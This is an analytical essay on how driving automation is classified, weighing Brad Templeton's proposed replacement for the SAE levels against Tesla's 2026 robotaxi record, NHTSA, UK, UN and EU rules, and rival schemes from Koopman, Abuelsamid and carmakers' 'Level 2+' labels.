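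Many of the crashes were trivial, and some were not the robotaxi's fault. Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, describes reports of a robotaxi touching an SUV at 0.4 miles per hour and of another driver hitting a robotaxi in a car park. Human drivers seldom report bumps like these, so the robotaxis' crash rate can't be compared with theirs. Two million miles is also far too little driving to estimate a death rate.

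The most awkward crashes for Tesla are five in which a remote employee was driving. Two of these happened before Tesla began removing safety monitors from the cars. In four of the five, the employee took over when the robotaxi had stopped or could not continue by itself. Motorhead found no such crash among more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company. Remote driving doesn't by itself disqualify Tesla from level 4, provided the car can stop safely without help, but it means Tesla has not removed the human driver from every trip.

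The strongest form of Templeton's thesis, that improving driver assistance will not produce a robocar, now looks wrong. Tesla started with a system that people had to supervise and ended up with taxis that carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. How far that counts as gradual improvement is debatable. The FSD of 2026 is more than a corrected version of the 2018 Autopilot, because in 2024 Tesla replaced most of the hand-written driving code with neural networks trained on video of people driving. Templeton could fairly call that a different way of thinking. But Tesla made the change inside a driver assistance product and tested it on paying customers, which is the evolutionary path he doubted.

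Tesla has also moved towards Templeton's view of what a robocar is. Musk used to talk about "a general solution that works anywhere", but The Standard's *Teslas once bullish tone on robotaxis shifts* reports that by July 2026 Tesla's executives were explaining how they would expand city by city, and gave differences in local regulation as a reason. The robotaxis use a modified version of FSD, while the version in customers' cars still needs a human to watch it. *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla has promised to remove that need next year. Removing supervision from well over a million private cars, wherever their owners choose to drive, would be a much harder test of Templeton's thesis than running 1,000 taxis in chosen cities.

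People are still dying in cars with the supervised systems switched on. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla's record month*, counts 236 crashes involving Tesla's driver assistance in July 2026, four of them fatal. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, report three more fatal crashes in November. These figures don't show that the systems caused the crashes, and Tesla's customers drive far more miles than its taxis do.

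Tesla's success may have worsened the first of the two confusions Templeton describes. In 2018, a Tesla owner who thought the car was almost a robocar was wrong. Today that owner may have a Model Y that runs software closely related to what drives empty Model Ys around Austin. This makes it harder to argue that driver assistance and self-driving are different technologies, although the owner still has to watch the road.

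## Templeton's replacement and what others adopted

A good replacement for the SAE levels would make it obvious whether the person in a Tesla has to watch the road. Templeton has published three versions of a replacement, in 2014, 2016 and 2018. All three describe a car by where it can drive, but they differ in how they treat the human.

### The proposal from 2014 to 2018

In 2014, Templeton suggested four terms for supervision. "Hands free" covered cruise control and level 2 systems. "Eyes free" was roughly level 3, where the human can look away. An "automatic" car could drive empty but needed a network connection so that a person could help it. An "autonomous" car could drive empty without a constant connection.

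A full description would combine one of these terms with a set of roads and speeds, such as "Eyes Free on the Highway". He also gave the example of a car that was automatic below 60 km/h and autonomous in car parks or below 20 km/h. He expected every car to be a mixture of this kind. A car might drive itself only at night, or use the streets around a school except when children were arriving or leaving. He admitted that the names were longer and more complex than numbers, but thought them more useful.

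Templeton also sorted road situations into eight classes by difficulty. "Controlled" roads had rules or structures that suited robocars. Motorways and traffic jams each had their own class, and the "very hard" class included fresh snow, police redirecting traffic and pedestrians darting into the road. He meant the scheme for discussion, not regulation, and warned that the classes had no strict order and would keep changing.

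Two years later, Templeton dropped the supervision terms. He called any car that could drive unsupervised a robocar, and the taxonomy would cover only the roads and conditions it could handle. He assumed that a human might drive it elsewhere, and in September 2017 he wrote for Robohub that the human was just one of the tools for operating outside certain domains.

In the 2018 version of his proposal, Templeton wanted SAE to move levels 0, 1 and 2 to a separate document, rename level 2 "Full Driver Assist", and explicitly retract the numbers. Operating domains would replace levels 3 to 5. His rough guess at the categories was "Highway", for roads that exclude pedestrians or cyclists, and "City-Fast" and "City-Slow", divided at about 25 miles per hour. Snow, rain, crowds, animals and children could mark further subdivisions.

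Level 5 would become a domain such as "all paved roads". Level 3 would become a domain that the car has to leave while moving, so a human must be ready to take over at the boundary. Templeton was ambivalent about Level 3. Earlier in the same essay, he wrote that standby-driver cars "don't really deserve a place in the taxonomy".

### Three cars in three vocabularies

The table applies SAE's terms and Templeton's to a Waymo robotaxi, a privately owned Tesla running supervised FSD, and a level 3 feature that drives in motorway traffic jams while the person behind the wheel reads.

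| Vehicle | SAE level and operating domain | 2014 terms | 2018 terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo robotaxi | Level 4, in mapped areas of certain cities | Automatic in mapped areas of certain cities | Robocar: City-Slow, City-Fast, and Highway where Waymo offers it |
| Supervised Tesla | Level 2, on most roads | Hands free on most roads | Full Driver Assist |
| Traffic jam feature | Level 3, on motorways at low speed | Eyes free in motorway traffic jams | Robocar: Highway, traffic jams only |

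Waymo's cars can request advice from remote staff. The word "automatic" in the 2014 wording indicates that a car may need a network connection to do so, a detail SAE's wording leaves out. The 2018 wording also omits this detail but gives a quick idea of the streets the car can use. It doesn't name the city, which a prospective passenger most needs to know.

The 2014 terms work least well for the Tesla. "Hands free" does not indicate that the driver must keep watching. It is also wrong for ordinary cruise control, which Templeton put in the same class even though the driver still has to steer. The 2018 term, "Full Driver Assist", makes it much clearer who is driving, though "full" could be confusing for a product called Full Self-Driving. But the 2018 scheme gives domains only to robocars, so a system that follows a motorway lane and one that turns left across city traffic would both be Full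 Driver Assist, just as both are level 2 today.

"Eyes free in motorway traffic jams" is probably the best description in the table, because a stranger can understand it without a chart. It lacks only a warning to stay awake. The 2018 version describes this feature less well. Templeton pointed out that a traffic jam system can hand over when the car is stopped or crawling, and that if nobody responds it can reasonably stop, since the traffic was slow anyway. Such a car need not leave its domain at speed, so it could lose the only mark that separates it from a robotaxi. Templeton might reply that if a car can always stop safely, its user may as well sleep. But a manufacturer that wasn't sure its car could always stop safely would still need a way to tell the buyer.

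### Weaknesses of the replacement

The first of three errors Templeton lists in the levels is that they define a vehicle by the role of the human in it. His own main division does much the same, since it separates driver assistance, which has a human who is "always present and alert", from robocars, which do not need one. He would presumably answer that he is separating two technologies and that the human's role merely follows from the difference. That answer is weaker now that Tesla uses closely related software in both its customers' cars and its robotaxis.

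*Unsafe At Any Level*, an opinion article in the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*, makes nearly the opposite complaint. Written by researchers who study automation in aviation and the military, it argues that the levels focus on the machine and leave the human with whatever tasks remain. It compares level 2 to a two-person assignment in which only your teammate has seen the instructions, but you may have to finish the job without notice and you take all the blame if the team fails.

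Both complaints are partly true, because the levels specify which tasks the human has but not whether a human can do them. Templeton's replacement would not fix this. The article's strongest objection is to level 2, and the 2018 proposal moves level 2 to another document under a new name.

Domains are also hard to standardise. Three road types and five yes-or-no conditions (snow, rain, crowds, animals and children) allow 96 combinations, even without including darkness or school hours. Templeton expected the line between fast and slow streets to move over time, and acknowledged that a car's real domain is a map of specific streets. A car rated "City-Slow" might still have to avoid a particular junction. He asked for only a "modest" taxonomy, because nobody in 2018 really knew which domains would make sense. However, a more modest taxonomy is less able to replace an exact description of where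 each car can drive.

Templeton's scheme also raises a legal problem. After a crash, police and insurers need to know who was responsible for the driving, and they cannot determine that from the label "City-Slow." His distinction between driver assistance and robocars is enough in simple cases. It is least helpful for a car with a standby driver, where responsibility can shift during a journey. He could leave this problem unresolved in 2014, when the scheme was only for discussion, but by 2018 he wanted NHTSA to endorse the new taxonomy or issue its own.

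### Regulators add domains but keep the human

NHTSA had by then moved some way towards Templeton's position. Its 2016 policy adopted SAE's levels but also heavily emphasized operating domains, which Templeton welcomed as "far better" than the levels alone. Its 2017 guidance also kept the levels and listed the operating domain as one of 12 voluntary safety elements.

Templeton wrote a four-part critique of NHTSA's 2016 policy. He later wrote on Robohub that, in its 2017 guidance, NHTSA seemed "to have paid attention to that commentary" and to similar commentary by others. This was his own guess about the guidance as a whole, which was shorter and less demanding than the 2016 policy. He noted in the same article that the guidance still included the levels.

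NHTSA still uses the SAE levels, but it also separates driver assistance from self-driving, as Templeton wanted. It collects crash reports on automated driving systems and, as a separate category, on "Level 2" driver assistance. In 2026, it sought to renew the scheme for three years.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 does not use the SAE's numbered levels. Under the Act, a car travels autonomously if its equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring the car or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. The government authorises features for particular locations and circumstances, and each feature either needs a "user-in-charge" or does not. While a feature that needs one is driving, the user-in-charge cannot be prosecuted for how the car drives, but can still be prosecuted over matters such as insurance. The Act combines operating domains with a clear division of legal responsibility,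 which Templeton's versions lack.

In June 2026, the UN's vehicle standards forum approved the first global rules for automated driving systems, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported. Manufacturers must show that their systems drive at least as well as a competent human. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's guide to the draft, explains that they must also describe the operating domain, including its geographic limits, road types, speed limits, weather, lighting and other traffic. The UN dealt with the difficulty of standardising domains by specifying which conditions manufacturers must describe and letting each manufacturer define its own domain.

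The UN rules also classify features by what they require from a human. According to *The UN GTR for ADS*, a reading of the text by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT, "ADSF-1" features need a user who can take over on request and "ADSF-2" features do not. SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), a proposal to the UN group, uses the same two classes, which roughly correspond to levels 3 and 4.

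The UN came closer to Templeton than SAE did on one point. AUTOCRYPT reports that an ADSF-1 car must bring itself to a safe state if its user fails to respond. SAE does not require this at level 3, but Templeton had assumed in 2016 that any such car would need to be able to do it. The similarity is not evidence that the UN's experts had read him, since regulators had an obvious safety reason for the requirement.

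The rules will take time to have much effect. The global regulation does not by itself change any country's law, and Sidley thought the United States would almost certainly not copy it. A parallel regulation, for countries that approve vehicles before sale, is still pending. The United Nations (2026) issued a notice on 30 July giving countries six months to object.

Related rules still use the SAE levels. The UN has a separate regulation for driver assistance, much as Templeton wanted a separate document, but its text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, refers to "levels 3 to 5 according to SAE J3016" to explain what driver assistance is not. China helped lead the drafting of the global rules, and Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports that China's own mandatory standards will add detailed requirements for levels 3 and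 4.

The EU has shown that regulating by domain can work when the domain is small. Since 2022 it had capped each type of driverless vehicle at 1,500 registrations a year. In March 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* set out technical requirements so that self-parking cars could be exempt from the cap. The feature may operate only in parking areas and at no more than 30 km/h, and the manufacturer must set its top speed to suit the place. Templeton had predicted in 2014 that parking would be among the first things cars did with nobody inside. The regulation does not name him, but legal texts seldom credit anyone's ideas, so the omission is little evidence of whether he influenced it.

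### SAE's revision and two rival schemes

SAE kept the levels when it revised J3016 in 2021. Barbara Wendling, who chaired the committee, told SAE International that the standard was a convention that "could be other than it is", but that people could not even argue about it without the vocabulary it had given them. She also called it an engineering document not really aimed at the public.

The revision added terms for remote support. Wendling's example was a driverless car stuck behind a double-parked vehicle, which it can pass only by crossing into the oncoming lane. Steering the car round with a joystick from an operations centre is remote driving, and the car is level 3. If the person there instead sends instructions and the car drives itself round, that is remote assistance, and the car is level 4. Templeton had drawn a similar distinction in 2014, but Wendling did not mention him and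 said the terms were added because companies running driverless vehicles in cities needed them.

Wendling's committee also wanted a "very bright line" between levels 0 to 2, which it called driver support, and levels 3 to 5. Templeton wanted to split the standard in two at the same point, but SAE kept a single scale. The only credit Templeton gets for SAE's revisions comes from his own claim about the earlier disclaimer about the order of the levels.

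Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who also wrote *Time to Formally Define Level 2+ Vehicle Automation*, took the human's role as his starting point. In April 2021 he proposed five modes for public discussion:

- Assistive: a human drives and the car helps.
- Supervised: the car drives and a human watches the road.
- Automated: the car drives safely by itself, but a responsible person looks after everything else, such as children's seat belts.
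- Autonomous: the car, or the organisation behind it, needs no human on board for any of this.
- Road testing: a trained safety driver supervises an experimental system.

Koopman gave each mode a rule for who is to blame. A supervising driver, for instance, is responsible unless the car does something that no reasonable driver could correct. During a road test, the testing organisation is responsible. The testing mode fills a gap, because SAE has no separate category for prototypes such as Uber's car in Tempe.

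The modes have a weak point at level 3, which Koopman classifies as "supervised" because he reads J3016 as requiring the human to monitor the car. SAE would dispute that, since it allows the standby driver to look away from the road. Koopman offered the modes as a complement to the engineering levels, although by 2024 he was also recommending them to anyone who wanted to abolish the levels. *Simplified Proposal for Vehicle Automation Modes*, on the website of the public education campaign PAVE, summarizes the idea. Neither Koopman's posts nor PAVE's summary mentions Templeton.

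Sam Abuelsamid, a former engineer who writes about cars, went further and dropped the level numbers for ordinary drivers. Wheel Bearings' *What Are the SAE Levels of Automated Driving?* (2022) reprints his scheme, which describes a car by whether the driver still needs their feet, hands, eyes or brain. Adaptive cruise control is feet-off. A level 3 traffic jam feature is feet-off, hands-off and eyes-off but brain-on, because the driver may watch a film but not sleep. In a robotaxi, all four are off.

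This scheme fixes the problem with Templeton's "hands free", since "eyes-on" makes clear that the driver of a level 2 car must keep watching the road. It also leaves out the domain, so a robotaxi that works in one city and a car that could drive anywhere get the same description. Abuelsamid did not claim to have invented the scheme. He could not remember where he had first heard it and offered to credit whoever came forward. Templeton used "hands free" and "eyes free" in 2014, but these are ordinary phrases, and the shared wording is the only connection between the two schemes.

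### "Level 2+" and "Level 2++"

Carmakers and their suppliers have extended SAE's levels on their own. Mobileye, which supplies driver-assistance technology, uses "Level 2+", and Mercedes-Benz has called its MB.Drive Assist Pro "Level 2++". According to The Autopian's *PSA*, Mercedes turned to that system as it dropped its level 3 system. By July 2026, Partridge's *Why L2++ might be the bridge between hype and reality* was presenting the label to the car trade as a possible way forward. These labels add to the levels instead of replacing them, which makes the levels look even more like the ladder that Templeton complained about.

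Wendling had already rejected such labels in 2021, telling SAE International, "There are no in-betweens!" The person in the driver's seat either has to pay attention or does not. The Autopian compares Mercedes's label to using "Kid++" for a clever six-year-old who can heat up a snack but still needs a babysitter.

They are right about responsibility, but a plus sign usually means that a system can handle junctions and city streets as well as motorway lanes, which the number alone doesn't show. Buyers have good reason to want that information. Templeton's 2014 format could include it by naming the roads, but his 2018 format would leave it out, because every such system would be labelled Full Driver Assist.

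The Autopian jokes that a "Level 2++" system should logically need even more human attention than level 2. Koopman makes nearly the same point seriously. He argues that people stop watching a system that drives well, so the car should have to keep everyone safe for the 10 or 30 seconds a driver may need to start paying attention again. He therefore wants regulators to treat "Level 2+" like level 3.
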